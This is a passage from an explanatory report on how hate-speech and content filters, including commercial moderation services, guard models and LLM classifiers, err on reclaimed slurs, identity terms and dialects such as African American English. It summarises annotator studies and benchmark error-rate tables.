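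In the second experiment, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and the gap was larger for posts containing the "-a" form of the n-word. The researchers had expected white annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but neither experiment showed this difference. Recruiting annotators by race alone would therefore not have removed the effect of their beliefs.

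A filter's scores may also reflect these beliefs. On the anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated slightly more with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of other annotators (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this analysis a pilot.

### Ways of settling a disagreement

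The usual method is a majority vote among annotators. It is simple, gives every text a single label, and cancels out careless answers. It also overrides the views of any group with few members among the annotators. If one labeller in six belongs to the group that a slur targets, the other five can outvote that person every time. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, calls majority vote a site of demographic discrimination and argues that it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds that majority labels can be inconsistent, with one sentence labelled hateful and another with similar content labelled harmless. This can easily happen when different people label the two sentences.

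The rule for combining annotators' votes can greatly change a filter's results. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective with their labels for posts containing the n-word, assuming a Black author. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.27 if one annotator's objection was enough to label a post hate speech and 0.74 if it took a majority.

Another remedy is to take labels only from members of the group concerned, who are more likely to recognize both a coded insult and a friendly use. To test how much difference this makes, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave 25,500 news comments to three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not measurably different from the African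 American pool's.

A small average difference between pools can hide large differences on particular comments. On about 12% of the comments, the average toxicity rating from a specialized pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These comments mentioned identity groups more often than the rest, and in-group raters were stricter on some of them and more lenient on others. Some of the 12% must be noise, since two sets of five people from the same pool would also sometimes differ by that much.

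The main objection to in-group labels is that group members disagree with each other, as the alphas for the 300 posts show. Someone still has to choose which members to ask and how to resolve their disagreements. Labeling also exposes people to abuse aimed at their own group, which is why Goyal and colleagues capped the share of likely toxic comments at 30%.

A tester can instead keep the whole spread of labels. If two people in six want a text blocked, the tester records one third instead of "acceptable". Blocking that text goes against two thirds of the labellers, while passing it goes against one third. No filter can satisfy everyone, but the test can measure how close it comes to the best possible result. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that models individual labellers, so that its operators can specify whose views should settle a disagreement.

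Showing how labellers split is more honest than hiding it, but the filter must still block the text or let it through, and whoever picks the jury or the cut-off makes that decision. Showing the split also takes many more labellers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate that a representative spread of views needs dozens or even hundreds of people per text. They also note that when labellers give their personal views, there is no way to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake.

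The last remedy is to ask people whether the text breaks the filter's written policy instead of whether they find it hateful. Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. Twenty annotators said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure much like alpha. Another twenty applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The remaining twenty received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so a definition alone did not help.

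This result also affects how to read the very low alphas for reclaimed slurs, where annotators gave their personal views. Detailed rules would probably have brought their answers closer together, but would have done so by deciding in advance the questions on which the annotators differed.

The chief objection to judging blocks by the company's policy is that the policy itself may treat a community badly, even when labellers agree perfectly on how to apply it. If a company bans every use of a slur, for example, blocking a reclaimed use counts as correct. Policies also have gaps, which labellers fill with their own views.

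Even the wording of the question can change people's judgments. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said whether an item had the features that a rule prohibited, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Those who saw the rule found fewer violations, by an average of under 8 percentage points for comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Models trained on the feature labels predicted too many violations. A filter built from answers to "Does this contain demeaning language?" may therefore block more than people would if asked to enforce the policy.

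The written policy is still the most workable standard for calculating an error rate, because the company has committed to it and outsiders can check the labels against it. Whether the policy is fair to the people it affects is a separate question, which the range of views within a community can help answer. A single figure combining the two would not show whether a filter was failing to follow its policy or following a bad one.

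### Who is speaking in generated text?

On the 300 posts, annotators were less willing to report a text when they thought its author belonged to the group. In generated text, it is often unclear who is speaking. Depending on the request, the words may be a character's, another writer's, the user's or the model's own.

A novelist might ask for a scene in which a bully shouts an anti-gay slur at a gay teenager, whose friends later use it affectionately among themselves. The story establishes which characters belong to the group the slur targets. The novelist's identity matters little to whether the scene is acceptable, since straight authors write gay characters. A filter that reads the whole scene has the context it needs to judge each use, but one that checks a few lines at a time may not. However, a user can also ask for a "scene" that is nothing but a page of abuse.

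In a translation, the speaker is the original author, whom the filter usually can't identify. The user may be the target of the message and want to know what it says. But the model still chooses the English words. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) explains that "Zorra", the title of Spain's 2024 Eurovision entry, literally means "vixen" but is often slang for the b-word. A filter will probably allow the translation "Vixen" but may block the slur, even though the slur may be closer to what the song means.

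In September 2023, Boicel entered a line from a Malcolm X speech containing the n-word into GPT-4. The system returned a content warning and withheld even the speaker's name. When Boicel uploaded a screenshot of the same line, the system explained it. This was an informal test of a filter on the user's message, but the same problem arises with an output filter when a student asks for the passage. An output filter also can't determine from the text alone whether a quotation is real. If the model invents a line containing a slur and attributes it to Malcolm X, the line lacks the historical value that would justify printing the word.

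The speaker's identity can still matter in a quotation. When a post included one, the few people who labelled the n-word posts were more likely to change their answer depending on whether the author was Black.

The last case is a chatbot that replies in the user's own dialect, such as African American English. The wording is the model's own, and users may not welcome the style. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang answered questions about short videos, with suggestions that GPT-4 had written in advance. Each person saw some suggestions in standard English and some in their own variety. The speakers of African American English preferred the standard version and trusted it slightly more. The queer slang speakers had no clear preference. Some participants felt mocked, while one said the answers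 in African American English "felt more like me talking".

None of this would justify a filter in blocking the dialect, because a reply can be awkward without breaking any policy. A reclaimed slur in such a reply is harder to defend, because the usual defense is that the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets, and a language model doesn't.

### Is the output the user's speech?

One way to resolve these cases is to treat what the model writes as the user's own speech. This makes sense for drafts. If a gay man asks for a birthday message to a close friend and wants the f-slur in it, he will read the draft, perhaps change it, and send it under his own name. He could type the word himself, and nobody would expect a word processor to stop him. If the message were not treated as his speech, he would have a worse tool than someone whose friends don't use reclaimed slurs.

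However, users often haven't chosen the words the model writes. Someone who asks for a joke may receive a slur, and may even be its target. Readers will also hold the company responsible for what its product writes.

Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, separates the rights of the user, the developer and the AI agent, and distinguishes a private conversation with a chatbot from publishing its output elsewhere. A user who publishes a text can adopt it as their own. In a private conversation the user is mainly a reader, but readers have interests too. The student who wants the Malcolm X passage can have a good reason to see it without being its speaker. Brown also discusses whether a right to receive information limits how governments may regulate chatbots.

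The practical objection is that a filter can't check who the user is, but models already respond to what users say about themselves. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) measured how often models refused to write jokes with and without a stated speaker. When the request named a blind speaker joking about able-bodied people, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by 30 percentage points and Grok's by about one. When a straight speaker joked about bisexual people, Claude's refusal rate rose by 20 points. The study measured refusals by models rather than blocks by a filter, but it shows that the same unverified claim affects some models much more than others.

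Chance and colleagues oppose predicting social media authors' identities from their writing or profiles because it supports surveillance, and the objection applies at least as strongly to private conversations. The alternative is for a company to take users at their word and accept that some will lie. A user gains very little by lying to get a slur for a single private message, since they could have typed it themselves, but much more by lying to get hundreds of different insults to post at strangers. The case for treating output as the user's speech is therefore strongest for short personal drafts and weakest for abuse produced in bulk.

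## How accurate are the filters in use?

In published tests, filters have wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 99% of acceptable texts and missed from under 1% to 100% of hateful ones. Some filters are better than others, but much of this variation comes from differences between the tests. For example, the same researchers tested Perspective on two collections of texts in the same year and found false-positive rates of 1% and 42%.

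### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Each service scores a text in several categories, which don't match the labels in the test collections. The researchers therefore used the highest score among the categories closest to each collection's definition of hate.

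Their four collections differ in text length and in how explicit the hate is. Civil Comments contains online comments averaging 48 words. HateXplain has posts of about 19 words, with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply a stereotype. ToxiGen is the only one with machine-written text, and its hateful statements are also mostly implicit. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

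| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | omitted |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The table omits OpenAI's results on ToxiGen because the published figures contradict each other. On a collection that is half hateful, accuracy should equal one minus the average of the two error rates. The paper gives error rates of 5.6% and 33.2%, which would make the accuracy 81%, but it reports 70%.

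Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. The words that triggered the flags suggest that many of those posts contain slurs, insults or the names of groups. On the two collections of mostly implicit hate, the services mainly erred by missing hateful text, except for Google's, which had a high false-positive rate on every collection. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

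Amazon's service did best on Civil Comments, with both error rates at about 8%. Perspective also did well there, with an AUC of 0.97. That is within the range of 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw, which also published Civil Comments, reports in its own documentation. On the other three collections, Perspective's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83, so a customer who relied on Jigsaw's figures would have greatly overestimated the filter's accuracy on texts unlike Jigsaw's.

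These results are more than two years old. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI gave little information about updates to their models, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the figures still apply.

### Which words set a filter off

The same study used matched pairs to test identity terms. Terms for LGBTQ people had the strongest and most consistent effect, raising the score in every service. Using "gay" instead of the corresponding majority term raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, so a test that used only that label would have missed most of the effect.

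The effect varied by group. Amazon's service had the largest increases for Muslim and Jewish terms, while terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the matching terms for white people. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. Differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences than in harmless ones, probably because a sentence that already scores near 1 has little room to score higher.

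To see which words drove the errors, the researchers estimated each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect on a text's score across versions with different combinations of words hidden. This took over a million queries. In the wrongly flagged texts, the words that raised scores most included "gay", "jews" and "muslim". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 such words were identity terms. In the missed texts, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped lower the scores.

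A classifier can easily learn this habit from its training data. For their matched pairs, the researchers used HateXplain sentences that contained a neutral identity term, and 85% of these sentences had the label "hateful". Among the sentences with Muslim terms, 97% had that label.

The category under which filters wrongly flag text also varies by group. Proebsting and colleagues tested Perspective, a Google Cloud service, OpenAI's moderation service, a version of Llama Guard and a system from Anthropic on seven collections of texts. The systems were more likely to wrongly flag texts about seven of the nine identity groups than other texts; the exceptions were straight people and Christians. They tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm or health content, texts about sexual orientation as sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Loosening only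 the hate speech threshold would therefore do little for a disabled user whose story was flagged as self-harm.

Some systems react to a slur whatever the rest of the sentence means. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems from OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. They generated 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a phrase that was usually hateful but sometimes neutral or positive, as in "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful even in positive sentences, while the others seemed to go by the overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

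These flags are correct if the policy prohibits every use of a slur. The sentence also isn't a good test of reclaimed use, because hardly anyone talks that way about their own group. The comparison still shows that two companies with the same rule could get opposite results by choosing different suppliers.

Filters seem to make fewer mistakes on harmless swearing, at least in short sentences. HateCheck includes cases such as "That's a great f***ing idea", and Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four systems in the original HateCheck study got nearly all of these right. Perspective, one of the four, did much worse on GPT-4's harmless replies in HateBench, over half of which contained swearing. Those replies were all about identity groups, so swearing combined with a group's name may be harder to classify than swearing alone. HateCheck also can't test how well a filter enforces a ban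 on swearing, because blocking these sentences counts as an error.

### What the errors consisted of

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen and assigned a cause to each. The sample had 928 wrong blocks and 1,086 misses. The table shows the main causes of wrong blocks as a share of each service's total.

| Cause of the wrong block | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
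|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Uses a slur without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmless swearing | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The low figures for dialect are shares of the errors, so they depend on how much dialect the two collections contain and could be low even if the services often block dialect. A 7% share of the wrong blocks would indicate a serious bias if 1% of the harmless texts were in African American English, but if 20% were, it would mean that the service handled the dialect better than other texts. Measuring the bias takes experiments that compare dialects directly.

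The figures for reclaimed slurs are also uncertain because the researchers put reclaimed slurs and other non-hateful uses of slurs in separate categories, and it's often hard to tell from a single post which one applies. Perspective has no errors for reclaimed slurs and the most for other non-hateful uses. Together, the two categories make up 20% to 23% of the wrong blocks for every service except Google's, where they make up 5%.

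Some blocks counted as errors may have been correct. The researchers judged that 10% of the texts counted as wrongly flagged by OpenAI and 13% of those by Perspective were hateful, and they were unsure about a further 13% and 11%. The two people who sorted the errors also often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement on wrong blocks was 0.61, so differences of a few percentage points in the table mean very little.

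Implicit hate was the most common cause of misses, accounting for 19% to 28% of them depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% of the misses referred to a group by an unusual name or description that the service apparently didn't recognize. Altered spellings accounted for at most 3%, although people often consider them the main way to get past a filter.

### Guard models and general-purpose models

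Newer filters based on language models also flag harmless text and miss harmful text, and the balance between these errors varies even more from one filter to another. Hu used seven test sets of about 200 items each, which cover hate and many other kinds of harm. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, which is similar in size, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

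The contrast was even sharper on the items from ToxiGen. Llama flagged 94% of the harmless statements, including one from a person who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo missed 72% of the hateful statements, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools."

Dedicated guard models wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33% across the six test sets in this comparison. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% and ShieldGemma 4%, but they missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items. WildGuard and Aegis were more balanced. WildGuard wrongly flagged 13% of harmless items and missed 11% of harmful ones, and Aegis wrongly flagged 19% and missed 17%.

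These figures aren't a fair ranking. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets, which probably helped them. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the texts it missed fall outside those four. Hu gives no separate results for dialects or for particular groups.

Sabadin and colleagues ran a harder test of five open systems, using HateCheck in eleven languages. They included only harmless cases that resemble hate speech (such as counter-speech, neutral mentions of groups and harmless swearing) and hateful cases without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The systems were a word list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages. Each cell below gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases missed.

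| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list's results show the weakness of relying on vocabulary. In English, most of the hateful cases it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused its false positives. With more words added, it caught more hate but also flagged more harmless cases. It flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test cases are in Latin letters.

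The larger guard models were much better at telling hateful text from harmless text, but not in every language. Averaged over nine languages, AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Native speakers who had labelled the Arabic cases got about 86% right, with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally, so the Arabic cases weren't impossible to judge.

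The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one threshold for all languages, it would block many more harmless cases in Portuguese than in French, and miss fewer harmful ones. A company could partly correct this by setting a separate threshold for each language, but the classifier's ranking of cases was close to chance in all eleven languages, so no threshold would separate harmful cases from harmless ones well.

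In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the systems in English, because HateCheck had already excluded the cases on which people disagreed. In French, three systems did about as well as the native speakers or better, but those speakers had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, whereas the test gave them isolated hateful or harmless statements.

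All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior in online conversations. They argue that filters should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, and Tuteliq would benefit if customers agreed. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released the result for every case, so others can check the figures. The error rates are more trustworthy than the larger argument, which they say is still untested.

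### Stories and ordinary conversations

Proebsting and colleagues found that the five systems they tested wrongly flagged a smaller share of longer texts like those people ask chatbots to write than of short online posts. The systems still tended to flag violence in plot summaries of PG-13 films. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American television shows, and OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial portion of them. Both results concern violence at least as much as hateful language, but losing a chapter to a filter may matter just as much to a novelist whichever category triggered it.

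Some of the most useful figures for ordinary conversations come from *PGuard* (2026), in which a team at Alibaba introduces its own filter, which reads signals inside the model while the model is writing. The team tested it and several other filters on two collections of text that it treated as harmless: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, a set of simple instructions and answers that a language model produced.

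| Filter | WildChat replies flagged | Alpaca replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| PGuard, six versions | 4.4% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 10.4% | 1.2% |

Alibaba has a stake in the results, though its new filter doesn't come out best on the WildChat replies. The rates may be too high, because they count every flag as a mistake, and chatbots do sometimes produce abusive or sexual text. They also cover every kind of harm the filters look for, so the share due to slurs, swearing or discriminatory language must be smaller. The paper doesn't report that share separately.

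The chatbot in the earlier example breaks the policy in one reply out of a thousand. If a filter blocked its replies automatically, only about 6% of the blocks would be correct even at the lowest WildChat false-positive rate, 1.4%. At PolyGuard's rate, under 1% would be correct.

### Why the rates differ so widely

A filter's false-positive rate can vary by a factor of more than fifty depending on the choice of text alone. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless English cases that Sabadin and colleagues took from HateCheck. In Alibaba's tests, it flagged 13% of the WildChat prompts, 3.9% of the WildChat replies and 0.5% of the Alpaca replies. Alibaba's rates were lower even though it used a stricter setting, which should have raised them.

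A filter's false positive rate depends on the text it is tested on. HateCheck's harmless cases resemble hate speech, so a filter that wrongly flags a quarter of them may still work well on recipes and homework. WildChat contains whatever people happened to ask, and Alpaca contains hardly anything that a filter might mistake for abuse. Miss rates also depend on the text, since a threat containing a slur is much easier to catch than a polite argument for excluding disabled children from school.

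A filter's measured accuracy also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the person running it has to decide how to treat the controversial texts. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the small version, they counted only "unsafe" as a flag. If they had also counted "controversial", the share of harmless cases flagged would have been between 78% and 85% in ten of the eleven languages.

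For general-purpose models, small changes to the instructions can have as large an effect. Hu asked each model to answer "A" to flag a text and "B" to pass it. The XSTest set includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 flagged 97% of these, but 33% when Hu swapped the two letters. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters lowered the rate from 97% to 49%.

On a set of moral judgments, OLMo wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the bad ones. After the answer letters were swapped, it wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2%. The model was apparently biased toward the letter "B", which partly explains why it looked lenient before the swap. A published error rate for a general-purpose model therefore applies only to the exact instructions that the tester used.

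Differences between a filter's policy and a collection's labels account for more of the spread in scores. A filter scores badly on a collection whose labels follow a different policy, as ShieldGemma did, and well on one that resembles its training data, as Perspective did. In Alibaba's tests on model replies, WildGuard's F1 ranged from 0.43 on one collection to 0.99 on another, so an accurate score from one collection can still be a misleading guide to how a filter performs on others.

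The same filter can also have a low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and a high one on HateCheck. Suppose one harmless reply in a hundred resembles the HateCheck cases, and the filter flags 26% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is then only about 0.8%, but a third of its wrong blocks fall on that one reply in a hundred. Someone who uses the chatbot mainly to write about being gay, or to answer racist abuse, could lose about a quarter of their replies.

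## How often do filters wrongly block dialect?

Published figures for how often filters wrongly flag African American English range from about 0.1% to 46%, though neither extreme comes from a test on chatbot replies. The lowest is for OpenAI's moderation service, which researchers tested on descriptions of photographs. The highest is for a classifier that another team trained on tweets in 2019.

### Classifiers trained on tweets

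Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or other abuse. They then ran the classifiers on samples of tweets from two groups of users, one with vocabulary typical of Black neighborhoods in the United States and the other with vocabulary typical of white neighborhoods. They sorted the users with a statistical model that other researchers had built by matching the locations of tweets with census data.

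Each of the five classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often for at least one kind of abuse. One labeled 17% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's. Another labeled 18% of the first group's tweets abusive, compared with 8% of the second group's. The rates were closer for harassment, at 3.2% and 2.3%. One classifier applied its "racism" label more often to the second group's tweets, but it hardly ever used that label for either group.

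Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two groups, so some of the flags may have been right, and these figures are not false-positive rates. The groups also used different words. The "-a" form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. But those two words can't explain most of the gap. Even if the first classifier had flagged every tweet from the first group that contained either word, and none from the second group, that would account for only about 4 of the 11 percentage points. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

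Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used two of the same collections and calculated false-positive rates. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, their first classifier wrongly called 46% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier, which was built to detect abusive tweets, the rates were 26% and 4.5%.

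Yet the first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94%) than on white-aligned English (88%). This is possible because annotators labelled nearly all of the African American English tweets offensive. If $x$ is the share of those tweets without that label, the classifier wrongly flagged $0.463x$ of all the African American English tweets. That can't exceed its overall error rate of 0.057 on them, so $x$ is at most 0.12. The 46% therefore describes a small and unusual set of tweets. The people who built the collection searched for tweets containing any of about 1,000 terms from an online list of hate speech, so even the inoffensive ones probably contained words that people often use as insults.

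Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on ordinary, unlabelled tweets. On average, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English a 39% probability of being offensive, and tweets in white-aligned English 19%. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that African American English is up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. When they grouped tweets by the race users had stated in a survey, the gap was narrower, at 20% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. One likely reason is that many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, or at all.

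### What the labellers knew

A classifier trained on labels reproduces the labellers' habits. In the first of these two collections, labellers were more likely to mark a tweet "offensive" the more its vocabulary resembled African American English (correlation 0.42).

Sap and colleagues tested whether labellers were misreading the dialect by asking online workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. The workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33% among those who saw the dialect and 30% among those told to consider race.

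Knowing the dialect had less effect on whether the workers themselves took offense. Only the instruction about race clearly reduced how often they did. The experiment shows that a label can depend on information that a text-only filter never receives, but it can't show which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected some answers.

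These classifiers react in large part to vocabulary rather than grammar. In 2019 Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. Speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless, with "his ass" meaning little more than "him". A company that prohibits all swearing might still want to block it, but no ordinary policy would justify blocking "he be working late" for its grammar.

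### A word list that removed dialect from training data

The largest gap in removal rates comes from a filter applied to training data rather than to a chatbot's replies. The creators of C4, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models, removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

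Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared how often the list removed pages in different dialects. It removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

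A later study supports the size of the effect but casts doubt on whether the pages behind the 42% were in African American English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) recounted the pages, and its totals imply that the list removed about 37% of those classified as African American English. Both studies classified the pages with the same program, a model trained on tweets. Three native speakers then read a sample and found features of the dialect in only 45% of the pages where the program was least confident and 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The list probably did remove African American English more often than standard English, but the exact percentages apply to pages that the program classified as the dialect.

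Newer training-data filters, which score web pages for language, toxicity or general quality, can have the same problem as word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these newer filters. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American English than to white-aligned English, making them more likely to discard it.

### Five dialects and three text filters

The most detailed recent measurements are of filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with 4,616 image requests in standard American English. 2,400 were harmless descriptions of animals, food, people and similar subjects, and 2,216 asked for content that a published test set classed as risky. To make matched pairs, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite every request in five dialects: African American English, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English.

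The researchers ran three text filters on the requests: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares each request with a list of harmful concepts and flags close matches; and OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless requests the filter flagged, then the share of harmful requests it missed.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
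|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% / 28.4% | 3.8% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% / 11.9% | 8.1% / 47.6% | 0.1% / 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 23.9% | 2.8% / 54.8% | 0.2% / 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% / 25.9% | 8.6% / 58.1% | 0.3% / 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 30.6% | 1.3% / 65.4% | 0.2% / 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% / 26.8% | 6.5% / 58.3% | 0.2% / 74.6% |

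NSFW-T wrongly flagged African American English about twice as often as standard English, and Chicano English nearly three times as often. A harmless request describing an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English, but a version with phrases such as "plain lil' bedroom" scored 0.69, above the threshold of 0.5. The filter also caught more of the harmful requests in African American English, much as it would have with a lower threshold.

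The filters did not do worse on every dialect. NSFW-T treated Indian English almost the same as standard English, and it made fewer errors of both kinds on Jamaican English. LatentGuard wrongly flagged African American English about twice as often as standard English, but it wrongly flagged Chicano and Indian English less often than standard English. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful requests in dialect, but only the extra flags on harmless requests are errors, because a filter should flag harmful ones.

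OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only two to six of every 2,400 harmless requests in each variety, but it missed more harmful requests in dialect than in standard language. It caught about 10% fewer harmful requests in African American English than in standard English, and about 15% fewer in Jamaican English. It also caught fewer in Bavarian (24%) than in standard German (32%), and fewer in Egyptian Arabic (25%) than in standard Arabic (28%).

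The test doesn't suit the general moderation service, which missed 70% of the "harmful" requests in standard English. More than a third of those requests asked for cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, and a general moderation service has little reason to flag most of those. No category in the test set was specifically for slurs or hateful language. The table therefore shows how the three filters react to dialect, not how well they detect discriminatory text written in it.

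### Typing errors as a control

A filter might flag dialect only because the spelling and wording are unfamiliar. To check this, Kim and colleagues took the standard requests and changed, deleted or swapped random letters. They kept adding errors until, by a separate model's measure, the misspelled request was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They did this five times with different errors and averaged the results. If unfamiliarity were the cause, typing errors should have produced about as many extra flags as dialect did.

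Typing errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, while African American English raised it by 17 points and Chicano English by 28. For example, a harmless request for a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English.

The results for the other two filters are much less clear. African American English raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 4.3 points, but typing errors alone raised it by 3.1. For Jamaican English, the typing errors had a larger effect than the dialect. Typing errors also account for over a third of the extra harmful requests that OpenAI's service missed in African American English and over half of those it missed in Jamaican English.

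Even for NSFW-T, the control does not rule out informal wording as a cause of some of the increase. The standard requests were strings of photographer's terms, such as "soft window light" and "shallow depth of field", and rewriting them in dialect also made them more casual. The skateboard request, for example, gained the phrase "a sick jump trick and stuff". A version in casual standard English would show how much of the increase came from slang and informality, and how much from features specific to African American English.

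### Machine-made and natural dialect

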